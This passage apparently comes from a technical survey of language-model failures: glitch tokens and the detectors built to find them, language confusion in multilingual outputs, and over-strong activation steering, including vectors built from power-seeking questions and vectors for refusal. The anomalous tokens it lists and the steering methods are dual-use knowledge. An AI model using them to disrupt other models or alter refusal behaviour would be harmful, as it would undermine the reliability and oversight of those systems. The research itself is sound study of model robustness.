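Some details remain unexplained. Yona and colleagues found sink neurons in all four models, but found this way of detecting the first token only in LLaMA-2. Even in LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks. Nearly every token in that model's vocabulary spikes in first position, so these words may need more copies than the experiment used. The mechanism also does not explain why the text that follows sometimes comes from the training data.

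## Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens hardly ever occurred in training. A single one in the input can make a model misread the text or reply with something unrelated, whereas the ordinary word in the last section caused trouble only after hundreds of repetitions.

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident and described them in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They had grouped the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary into clusters and were looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The leading space is part of the token.) Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings.

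When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, sometimes replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter, or insulted the user. Some replies changed from run to run at temperature 0, which should always give the same text. The researchers guess that several tokens had almost equal scores, and that rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

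They then had davinci-instruct-beta repeat every token in the vocabulary, and passed the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT. That left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were word fragments that ChatGPT completed, such as "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". Only the other 133 or so were truly strange. Later studies use different criteria to separate these groups, so their counts differ greatly.

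### Why some tokens get almost no training

Developers usually fix the vocabulary before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. A string that is common in the tokenizer's data therefore gets its own token. If that string is rare in the model's training data, the token's vectors get hardly any training.

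The token " davidjl" is a likely example. Willison suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that it comes from the username davidjl123, whose owner had 163,477 posts in a Reddit forum for counting. GPT-4 read the token as "jndl" or "JDL".

Merging also leaves fragments behind. The tokenizer had to create " TheNitrome" to build " TheNitromeFan", but once the longer token exists, the shorter one rarely appears alone. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several long tokens of the code model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeats Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

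If mismatched data is the cause, a model with a borrowed tokenizer should have more of these tokens than one whose tokenizer was built from its own training data. Land and Bartolo's counts fit this prediction well. A token is "confirmed" in the table if the model hardly ever outputs it, even when prompted to.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens, of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
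| Pythia 6.7B | Same tokenizer, same training data | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Same tokenizer, different training data | 178 of 993 |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2, different training data | 200 of 999 |

The first three models share a tokenizer, but OLMo has more than ten times as many confirmed tokens as the other two. Likewise, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed token in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on both the tokenizer and the model.

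### The shared direction of unused tokens

Each token has an input vector in the embedding matrix and an output vector in the unembedding matrix. Some models use one matrix for both, but most large ones have two. When the matrices are separate, only weight decay changes the input vector of a token that never appears in the training text, shrinking it toward zero. The token's output vector still changes at every training step.

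Let $h$ be the final hidden state, meaning the residual stream after the last normalisation, and let $w_i$ be the output vector of token $i$. The token's logit is $w_i \cdot h$, and its probability is $p_i$. If the correct next token is $y$, training reduces the loss $-\log p_y$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then changes each output vector by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[i=y] - p_i)\,h$$

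where $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The correct token's vector moves toward $h$, and all the others move away from it. An unused token is never correct, so after $T$ steps its vector is

$$w_i(T) = w_i(0) - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{i,t}\,h_t$$

Hidden states differ from one step to the next, but their average isn't zero. Suppose they alternate between $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and $\eta p_i$ is 0.1. An output vector that starts at $(0, 0)$ moves to $(-0.2, -0.1)$ and then to $(-0.4, 0)$. The changes in the second coordinate cancel while those in the first add up, so every unused token's output vector drifts roughly opposite to the average hidden state. The drift slows as the token's probability falls, but it doesn't reverse unless the token appears in the text.

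In real training, the direction is only approximate, because common optimisers rescale each entry of the update and weight decay may pull the vector back toward zero. Land and Bartolo call their version of this account a working hypothesis. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) tested part of it by freezing the vectors of rare tokens during training. The embeddings stayed more evenly spread over different directions, and the model predicted frequent tokens better. Once training of the rare vectors began, they quickly became less evenly spread, and the frequent ones followed. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work that reached a similar explanation, in which softmax training pushes rare and unused tokens in one consistent direction.

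The start-of-text marker is a good check because a model reads it constantly but never has to predict it. In AI21's Jamba model, Land and Bartolo's prompts never raised the marker's probability above about one in 100 million. The model had clearly seen the marker in training, so a model can see a token often as input and still be very unlikely to output it.

### What would happen if the hidden state reversed

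If the vectors of unused tokens point away from the average hidden state, a disturbance that reverses the hidden state should raise all their logits together. Suppose a vocabulary has two ordinary tokens, "cat" and "dog", and two unused ones, G1 and G2.

| Token | Output vector | Logit at $h=(2,1)$ | Probability | Logit at $h=(-2,-1)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 2) | 4.0 | 98.0% | −4.0 | 0.04% |
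| dog | (1, −2) | 0.0 | 1.8% | 0.0 | 2.4% |
| G1 | (−1.5, 0.1) | −2.9 | 0.1% | 2.9 | 43.9% |
| G2 | (−1.5, −0.1) | −3.1 | 0.1% | 3.1 | 53.6% |

The two unused tokens together have a probability of about 0.2 percent in the normal state and more than 97 percent in the reversed state.

Land and Bartolo did not test this prediction. Their results support only its premise, that unused tokens have very low scores in normal operation and output vectors that point in similar directions.

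The prediction also applies only to disturbances that reverse the shared component of the hidden state. Removing that component without reversing it would give $h = (0, 1)$, and "cat" would still lead with 77 percent. Random noise is unlikely to cause a reversal. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it would have to be about 64 times as long as the shared component to cancel it, and half the time it would strengthen the component instead. A fixed vector pointing against the average state would be far more effective.

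A reversal would also look different from a repetition loop, at least at first. If 2,450 unused tokens had nearly equal scores and shared all the probability, the entropy would be about 11 bits, whereas in a loop it is near zero. Sampling would produce a jumble of unrelated fragments. Greedy decoding would pick whichever token scored slightly higher, and that token would disturb the model again when fed back as input.

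### Finding glitch tokens

Land and Bartolo used this geometry to build a detector. They first discard tokens that ordinary text can't produce and tokens that hold only part of a character. For models with a single table, they average the output vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, to get a reference vector $u$. They then rank the remaining tokens by cosine distance from it:

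$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\|w_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

For models with separate input and output tables, the method ranks tokens by the length of their input vectors, since weight decay or a small starting value leaves untrained vectors short. It then tests the 2 percent of tokens with the shortest vectors, using three repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely. A token is confirmed as a glitch token if its probability stays below 1 percent on all three.

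OLMo's training data is public, so they could check the ranking against real token counts. The distances and lengths correlated closely with how often each token had occurred. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, and testing only the 993 top-ranked tokens confirmed 175. Confirmed tokens made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary in most models, but 1.6 percent (2,450 tokens) in Qwen1.5 32B.

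*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents GlitchHunter, a detector that relies on glitch tokens lying close together in embedding space. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the network into clusters and tests 5 percent of each cluster. It keeps the clusters in which a tested token fails, and repeats the process until no more clusters drop out. Across eight models, 99 percent of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63 percent of all glitch tokens. It took between 41 and 124 minutes per model, while testing every token took between 237 and 644 minutes.

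In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns and feed-forward activations in the chat version of Llama 2 7B differed between glitch and normal tokens, with the largest differences from layer 19 onward. Their detector prompts the model to repeat a random 10 percent of the vocabulary and records the activations. It reduces each record to 75 numbers, trains a classifier on them, and applies the classifier to the remaining tokens. Finally, it prompts the model to repeat every flagged token.

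GlitchProber found 64 percent of the glitch tokens across five models, compared with 27 percent for GlitchHunter. None of GlitchProber's reports were false, as expected, because its last step removes any flagged token that the model can repeat.

GlitchMiner searches for uncertainty instead. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, ask the model to repeat a token and measure the entropy at the point where the token should appear. Calculating this for every token would be slow, so they estimate it for the 32 nearest neighbours $t$ of a starting token $t_0$:

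$$\hat H(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla_e H(t_0)^\top (e_t - e_{t_0})$$

Here $e_t$ is a token's embedding, and the gradient shows how the entropy changes as the embedding moves. They test the eight neighbours with the highest estimated entropy and use the one with the highest measured entropy as the next starting token. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts.

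Averaged over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested were glitch tokens, compared with 554 for Land and Bartolo's method and 41 for GlitchHunter. Land and Bartolo's method was better in some cases, such as the first 1,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B. Glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in every model. This fits Rumbelow and Watkins's guess that near-ties explain the changing replies at temperature 0.

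GlitchHunter's performance varies so much between studies partly because the studies define glitch tokens differently. Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Zhang and colleagues identified 6,425 glitch tokens among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens by asking the model to repeat each one. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 in the base version of Llama 2 7B, though they tested only 639 candidates.

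Many of the extra tokens are probably not under-trained. By Li and colleagues' definition, glitch tokens averaged about 2 percent or more of all tokens in each of three public sets of instructions and chats. Tokens that common are unlikely to be almost absent from training. The broader definitions also count fragments like "ignty", which a model may understand but won't write in isolation.

### Glitch tokens in current models

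*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey, uses a broad definition of glitch tokens. It tested ten open-weight models by having them repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails to repeat | Fails at least one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
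| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |

These figures probably greatly overstate the number of under-trained tokens. Llama 3.1 8B failed to repeat 11,733 tokens, about 21 times as many as Land and Bartolo had confirmed in the earlier Llama 3 8B. The failure rate also depends on how capable the model is. Llama 3.1 70B uses the same tokenizer as the 8B version but failed at least one task on 12.4 percent of tokens, compared with 17.2 percent for the 8B version.

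Tang and colleagues' repair method helps show how much of the problem lies in the tokens themselves. It replaces each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string before the model reads the text, and leaves the model unchanged. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, gave an answer about a fort-building game, but answered correctly after the replacement.

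The method repaired an average of 85 percent of glitch tokens on prompts not used to choose the replacements. This suggests that for most of these tokens, the model can handle the string and the failure comes from the single token that represents it. But the choice of replacement mattered a lot. Splitting each token one merge back repaired only 38 to 44 percent in the three models tested, and spelling it out in characters or bytes repaired at most 54 percent. Some failures may therefore have causes other than missing training, although unusual splits can also confuse a model.

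Developers still reuse tokenizers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes open-weight models whose vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one used for GPT-4o. In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), fi-le counted about 936 tokens with unusually short embeddings, or 0.5 percent of that vocabulary. That share is within Land and Bartolo's usual range, but short embeddings alone don't show that the tokens cause failures. The length of an untrained vector depends on its starting value and on how the developer applied weight decay.

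There is less evidence about the strongest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite cases from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but neither clearly involves a glitch token. The GPT-6 case is a bug report about an endless repetition loop. The Claude case involves a prompt made up of common words, "see the below" followed by a dash. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, which describes the case, suggests that Claude was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt.

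### Do disturbed models produce glitch tokens?

Almost all of this evidence concerns glitch tokens as inputs that disturb a model. Very little shows a disturbed model producing them.

The closest evidence comes from some of the replies that Rumbelow and Watkins collected. When they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat "EStreamFrame", it answered "SpaceEngineers" in one reply and "?????-?????-" in another. All three strings are on their list of strange tokens. They don't report how often such replies occurred. The printed text also doesn't show which tokens the model chose, since it could have built "SpaceEngineers" from ordinary pieces. Even if the model did output glitch tokens, it may have copied the wrong one because their embeddings lie close together, which would not require a reversed hidden state.

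Land and Bartolo saw something similar in Mistral's "large" model. When they tested strings that often cause trouble, the model occasionally replied with control tokens, including a marker for tool calls and a numbered token. The numbered token may have been a placeholder never used in training, which would make it a better example of a model outputting an unused token. But they give no counts for this either, and the disturbance again came from the input.

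Other replies to glitch tokens look more like familiar failures. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI models older than GPT-4o replied with wrong strings or output that degraded into repetition. Li and colleagues sorted the wrong replies of seven models into five types, none of which was "another glitch token". They classed 72 percent of GPT-4's failures on the repetition task as "random characters". They used this label for input tokens made up only of punctuation and other non-letter characters, so the figure partly reflects their choice of inputs.

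Glitch tokens mostly don't appear in the experiments described earlier, which used other kinds of disturbance. This suggests that disturbed models don't generally converge on them. Models in the 17-model census often ended at common tokens such as the newline, and deleting a super weight favoured common words, although one sample contained Greek and Chinese characters. Rare characters are weak evidence of glitch tokens because software faults can also produce them, and a character that is rare in English text may still have had plenty of training.

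A direct test would reverse the shared component of the final hidden state and measure the total probability of tokens already known to be unused. The control would be a push of the same size in a random direction. Recording the tokens as well as the printed text would show whether the model had produced a glitch token.

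## Slipping into another language or script

Foreign words or characters in an answer don't have to be glitch tokens. Usually they are ordinary tokens that the model learned well but that belong to the wrong language. A user may write in Korean and receive an answer in English, or an answer in Korean with a few Ukrainian words in it. Undamaged models do this in normal use, and the text often still makes sense to someone who reads both languages. (Some stray characters have an outside cause. In 2025, for example, a serving fault put Thai and Chinese characters into some of Claude's answers.)

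### Answers in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) named this failure language confusion and introduced a benchmark for it, with 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages. In 2,600 of them, the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt. The other 4,500 are English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. An answer passes only if an automatic detector finds that every line is in the right language.

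| Model | Pass rate, same-language prompts | Pass rate, English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |

The Llama models mostly slipped into English. Llama 3 70B stayed in the right language on 98 percent of the Spanish prompts, 31 percent of the German ones and none of the Korean ones. Complex prompts and high sampling temperatures made the confusion worse. Llama 3.1 almost never had this problem when it was supposed to reply in the language of the prompt, so better training can evidently remove most of it.

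These models are all from 2024 or earlier. *TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) still found language confusion in more recent open models, and the Korean answer with Ukrainian words comes from its tests of Llama 3.1 8B. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that reasoning models left the requested language more often as tasks became harder, while models without reasoning stayed consistent. In one test, the reasoning models could reason in any language and only had to answer in the requested one. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still fell below 90 percent consistency in six of eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning did so in seven.

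### Mixed languages in DeepSeek's reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a related problem in R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without first imitating worked examples. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. The reward depended only on a correct final answer and the right format, so switching languages did not lower it.

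When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward for staying in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

A chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language scores 0.95. DeepSeek trained a 7B model with and without this reward. Language consistency fell steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower. Even with the reward, R1 still mixes languages at times, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the published paper.

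The small loss in coding suggests that mixing languages may sometimes be useful. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason mainly in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. These models usually did better than models that reasoned in only one of the two languages. But the researchers designed that mixture, so the result is only weak evidence that mixing helps when a model starts doing it by itself.

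A cruder reward can backfire. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a training method that gives a yes-or-no reward based on a language detector. The trained model often wrote reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. When Choo and colleagues rewarded whole answers for containing no foreign words, the answers became shorter and shorter, perhaps because a short answer has fewer places where a foreign word could appear.

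### From meaning to words

The leading explanation is that a model selects the content of its output before it selects the language. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* using the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to list the tokens the model would be most likely to output if that layer were the last.

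They gave Llama 2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. They chose words for which both the Chinese and the English version were single tokens, so that they could read off both probabilities at every layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the process had three phases:

1. In layers 1 to 40, the entropy was about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. No language stood out.
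2. In layers 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits and the leading token was the English word, "flower".
3. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because 89.7 percent of Llama 2's training text was English. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese, because most of the residual stream in those layers pointed in directions that hardly affect the logits, so the logit lens could not detect what it contained.

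*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) supports this with an intervention. The researchers steered models toward a topic while the models wrote in various languages, and steering vectors computed from English text worked better than those from other languages. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on decoding the middle layers.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared up to 12 models and found that how English the middle layers look depends on the measuring method. On the same hidden states, the logit lens gave English a large share. A second method, which matches each state to the language whose cluster of activations it most resembles, gave English a much smaller share and the language of the prompt a much larger one. English was also weaker in Aya-23-8B and Apertus-8B, which are more multilingual than Llama 2. The claim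 that models "think in English" is therefore too strong. But the explanation of language confusion depends mainly on the late layers determining the output language, and the logit lens results for all three models fit that.

A toy example with two coordinates shows how the language can change while the meaning stays the same. The first coordinate of the hidden state represents meaning and the second represents language. The output vectors are (1, −1) for "flower" in English, (1, 1) for "flower" in Chinese, (−1, −1) for "table" in English and (−1, 1) for "table" in Chinese. Suppose the middle layers produce the state (4, −1), which leans slightly toward English, and the late layers then add 2 to the second coordinate. The final state is (4, 1), which gives Chinese "flower" a logit of 5 and a probability of 88 percent, and English "flower" a logit of 3.

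Now suppose the late layers add only 0.8. The state is then (4, −0.2), and English "flower" has a logit of 4.2, compared with 3.8 for the same word in the correct language. Both words for "table" have logits below −3, so the model still outputs a word for "flower", but in the wrong language. Changing the meaning would take a push of more than 4 along the first coordinate.

### Locating and correcting the fault

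Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied this failure in Llama 3 8B, which passed only 36.5 percent of the benchmark's same-language prompts. They focused on the confusion point, the first wrong-language token in an answer.

In one experiment, they replaced only that token with the one a multilingual version of the same model would have written. The pass rate rose to 68.9 percent. One token has this much effect because the model continues from what it has already written, so an answer that starts in English will probably stay in English. In the answers that still failed, either the new token didn't correct the language or the model slipped again later.

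Nie and colleagues also compared correct and confused answers layer by layer, using the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. English tokens dominated the middle layers in both cases, but the target language overtook English in the last few layers only in correct answers. The tuned lens should favour the language of the finished answer, so finding English in the middle layers for correct Chinese or Arabic answers is fairly convincing.

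To find the neurons responsible, they calculated how much each feed-forward neuron's output directly raised the log-probability of the wrong token. Nearly all the important neurons were in the final layers. The method somewhat favours late layers because it misses early neurons that act through later ones. They got stronger evidence by switching off 100 neurons, chosen in three different ways.

| Neurons switched off | Lines in the right language |
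|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| Those most often among the important ones | 35.8% |
| Those with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Those whose importance fell most after multilingual training | 77.8% |

The model has almost 460,000 such neurons, so 100 is a tiny fraction. Removing neurons was enough to bring back the target language, so the signal for that language must often have been present already, and these neurons were overriding it. Removing the first group of 100 neurons made no difference, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from damaging the late layers in general.

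The edit had little effect on two other language tests, but its benefit varied by language. Accuracy rose from 28 to 89 percent for Russian, but only from 24 to 40 percent for Korean. The model with multilingual training wrote about 98 percent of lines in the right language, so Nie and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the edit matches multilingual training for most languages.

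*Language Arithmetics* (2025) also found language-specific neurons concentrated in the last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and changed the output language by switching off one language's neurons and activating another's. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) found the direction along which translations of the same sentences differ most, and steered the model along it.

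Choo and colleagues instead retrain the model at the confusion point, much as Liquid AI's later method does at the start of a loop. They take the most probable candidates for that token and check which ones lead to foreign characters. Each candidate $i$ has a probability $p_i$ and a reward $R_i$, and its training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the signals so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose two Korean candidates have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and a reward of 1, and a Ukrainian candidate has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0. The signals are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. Training pushes the Ukrainian token down and raises the Korean tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so it has little effect on which Korean word the model prefers.

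This training also lowered the probability of wrong-language tokens that were not among the candidates, as we would expect if the tokens of a language share a component in the hidden state, like the second coordinate in the toy example.

### How far the language can be steered

Earlier studies showed that a simple linear classifier can often identify a text's language from a model's activations, but that doesn't establish that the model uses the same information when it writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, August 2026) tests directly whether this information controls the output language, using about 1.32 million outputs from seven models in four families. It reports no classifier accuracy of its own.

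For each layer, Srivastav collected activations from thousands of United Nations sentences in two languages and found the main directions along which they vary. The language axis $d$ is the direction that best separates the two languages. Steering adds a multiple of it to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta\,d$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average distance between English and Chinese activations along the axis, so $\alpha = 1$ moves a typical English activation to where a typical Chinese one is.

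In Qwen 3.5-2B, with English prompts and $\alpha = 5$ at layer 18, 99.4 percent of output characters were Chinese. With a random push of the same size, 2.7 percent were. Four larger models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, each allowed complete control in both directions between English and Chinese for at least one setting. The best layers differed between models and language pairs.

Switching the output language was easier in one direction than the other. The next table shows the share of outputs that reached the target language without heavy repetition, across the layers and strengths tested.

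| Model | Language pair | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English and Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English and Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | English and Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | English and Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B | English and Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
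| Llama 3.2 1B | English and Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

The score for English and Chinese counts only Chinese characters, so any text without them passes as English, which may inflate the last column. This can't fully explain English's advantage, because the score for English and Spanish uses a language detector and also favours English. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction had a consistent advantage.

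A model can switch to the target language without giving a good answer. Srivastav gave Qwen 3.5-2B 200 school science questions in English and steered it toward Chinese. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese on 98 percent of the questions, and accuracy fell from 92 to 80.5 percent, mainly because some outputs contained no valid answer. Among the outputs with a valid answer, accuracy was 92.5 percent, so the change of language preserved most of the meaning. With strong steering, every output contained Chinese, but none contained a valid answer.

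Pushes near the end of the network were the most destructive. Srivastav examined 20 combinations of model and steering direction, and in all of them the output broke down when the push to the late layers was strong enough, typically from about three quarters of the way through the network. Repetition rose sharply, and the entropy of the output fell in 19 of the 20. The text could still be entirely in the target language, so a test that checked only the language would have counted it as a success.

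Normalisation is a likely reason. In the toy example, suppose a late push moves the state from (4, 1) to (4, 60). Normalisation then shrinks the vector to its earlier length, giving about (0.27, 4.11). Chinese is now certain, but "flower" leads "table" by only 63 to 37 percent, so most of the information about meaning is gone. In a real model, the push also raises the scores of some Chinese tokens more than others, so the model may choose the same few at every step, whatever the text is about. Srivastav didn't test this explanation. The experiments also used values of $\alpha$ as high as 30 and greedy decoding, which itself encourages repetition. Outputs were at most 40 tokens long, too short to show whether a loop would last.

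### Why one script appears and not another

A particular script might appear because it makes up a large share of the training text, because it has many tokens in the vocabulary, or because its usual activations lie close to the model's disturbed activations. These explanations are hard to separate, since a language with a lot of training text usually gets many tokens too.

Training text affects which languages a model favours. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) repeated Wendler and colleagues' tests in Japanese. Llama's middle layers favoured English. Swallow, a Llama model trained further on Japanese, gave Japanese a noticeable probability there. LLM-jp, trained on English and Japanese from the start, showed almost no English when repeating or completing Japanese text. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese fits this pattern.

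But the share of training text doesn't explain everything. Llama 2's training text was 0.17 percent German and 0.13 percent Chinese, according to Wendler and colleagues. When Marchisio and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B in English for answers in those languages, its answers passed the language check 52 percent of the time for German and 11 percent for Chinese.

Vocabulary may account for part of that gap. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reports that Llama 2 uses an average of 3.8 tokens per Chinese word, while the Chinese model Baichuan2 uses 1.6. Wendler and colleagues' results also point to vocabulary. When Llama 2 had to repeat a word, English appeared in the middle layers before French, German or Russian did, but not before Chinese. All the Chinese words in that test were single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French words, 43 percent of the German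 and 13 percent of the Russian. A word with its own token may therefore not have to pass through English first, even in a language with very little training text.

The best evidence for closeness comes from disturbances that aren't designed to favour any language. In some of the larger Qwen models, Srivastav found that random pushes moved the output noticeably toward English. Removing the language component from the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, which puts every activation midway between the two languages, cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 percent. If the two languages were equally easy to reach from the midpoint, the output should have stayed more mixed. A shortage of Chinese tokens is an unlikely cause, because the tokenizer of the earlier Qwen2.5 splits Chinese about as efficiently as English. But closeness may itself result from training on a lot of English, in which case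 it explains how the training share has its effect and isn't really a rival explanation.

Separating the three would require training models for that purpose, and suitable designs exist. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the share of English from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, with a fixed total of 100 billion tokens. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) changed the tokenizer but kept the source texts the same. This didn't completely isolate the effect of the vocabulary, because packing the text into training sequences discarded 30 to 44 percent of it, depending on the tokenizer. That raised Chinese's share by up to 38 percent and lowered Tamil's by up to 41 percent.

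Neither study measured which script a disturbed model switches to. One could apply random perturbations of equal size to each of their models and count the scripts that appear. To test whether closeness matters, one could compare languages with similar shares of the training text and the vocabulary, and check whether the one with the nearest activations appears most often.

The Ukrainian words in Llama 3.1 8B's Korean answer don't easily fit any of the three explanations. Ukrainian is unlikely to be the most common language in either the training text or the vocabulary, and Choo and colleagues did not measure how close Ukrainian activations are to Korean ones. If the model was sampling, it may have picked an unlikely Ukrainian token by chance, which then led to the others.

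## Steering a model too hard

The pushes along the language axis in the last section are one example of steering. Researchers have also made steering vectors for joy, honesty, refusal and many other traits. A small push usually has no visible effect, and a larger one often has the intended effect. A push that is too strong makes the model repeat itself, stop abruptly or write gibberish.

### Making the vector and setting its strength

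Most methods start from pairs of texts that differ in one respect. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, used multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking. One question asks whether more power would help the model reach its objectives. They added "(A)", the power-seeking answer, to one copy and "(B)" to the other. They then ran both copies through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token in one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

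$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Averaging cancels much of what varies between questions and keeps the difference between the two answers. The benefit of adding more pairs levelled off at around 80 to 100. During generation, the software adds $\alpha v$ to the stream $h$ at that layer, where $v$ is the average and $\alpha$ is the strength.

The same $\alpha$ can be a tiny push in one layer and a huge one in another, because the length of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of the stream's own length:

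$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the steering vector scaled to length one. If $v$ is perpendicular to $h$, a relative strength of 0.1 turns the stream by about 6 degrees, 0.5 by 27 degrees, 1 by 45 degrees and 10 by 84 degrees. Since the layers respond mostly to direction, the angle is a more useful measure of how strongly the model is steered than the raw strength.

Some methods control the angle directly. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that adding a vector is sensitive to its strength, and rotates the activation within a fixed plane instead. Rotating by any angle leaves the part of the activation outside that plane unchanged, so it can't overwhelm the rest of the text's meaning as adding a very long vector can.

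### From no effect to collapse

Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct toward a trait at increasing strengths. The share of answers that matched the trait rose up to a strength of about 2, then fell. In the 70B model, steering worked up to about 6. The researchers report that the output was gibberish beyond 10.

The paper concludes that larger models resist damage better, but it measures steering strength in multiples of the raw vectors, so a strength of 2 may be a smaller dose in the larger model. The 70B model's curve looked like a stretched version of the 8B model's, as a difference in dose would produce. The conclusion also conflicts with results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model's score rose by 3.7 percent and the 70B model's fell by 8.4 percent.

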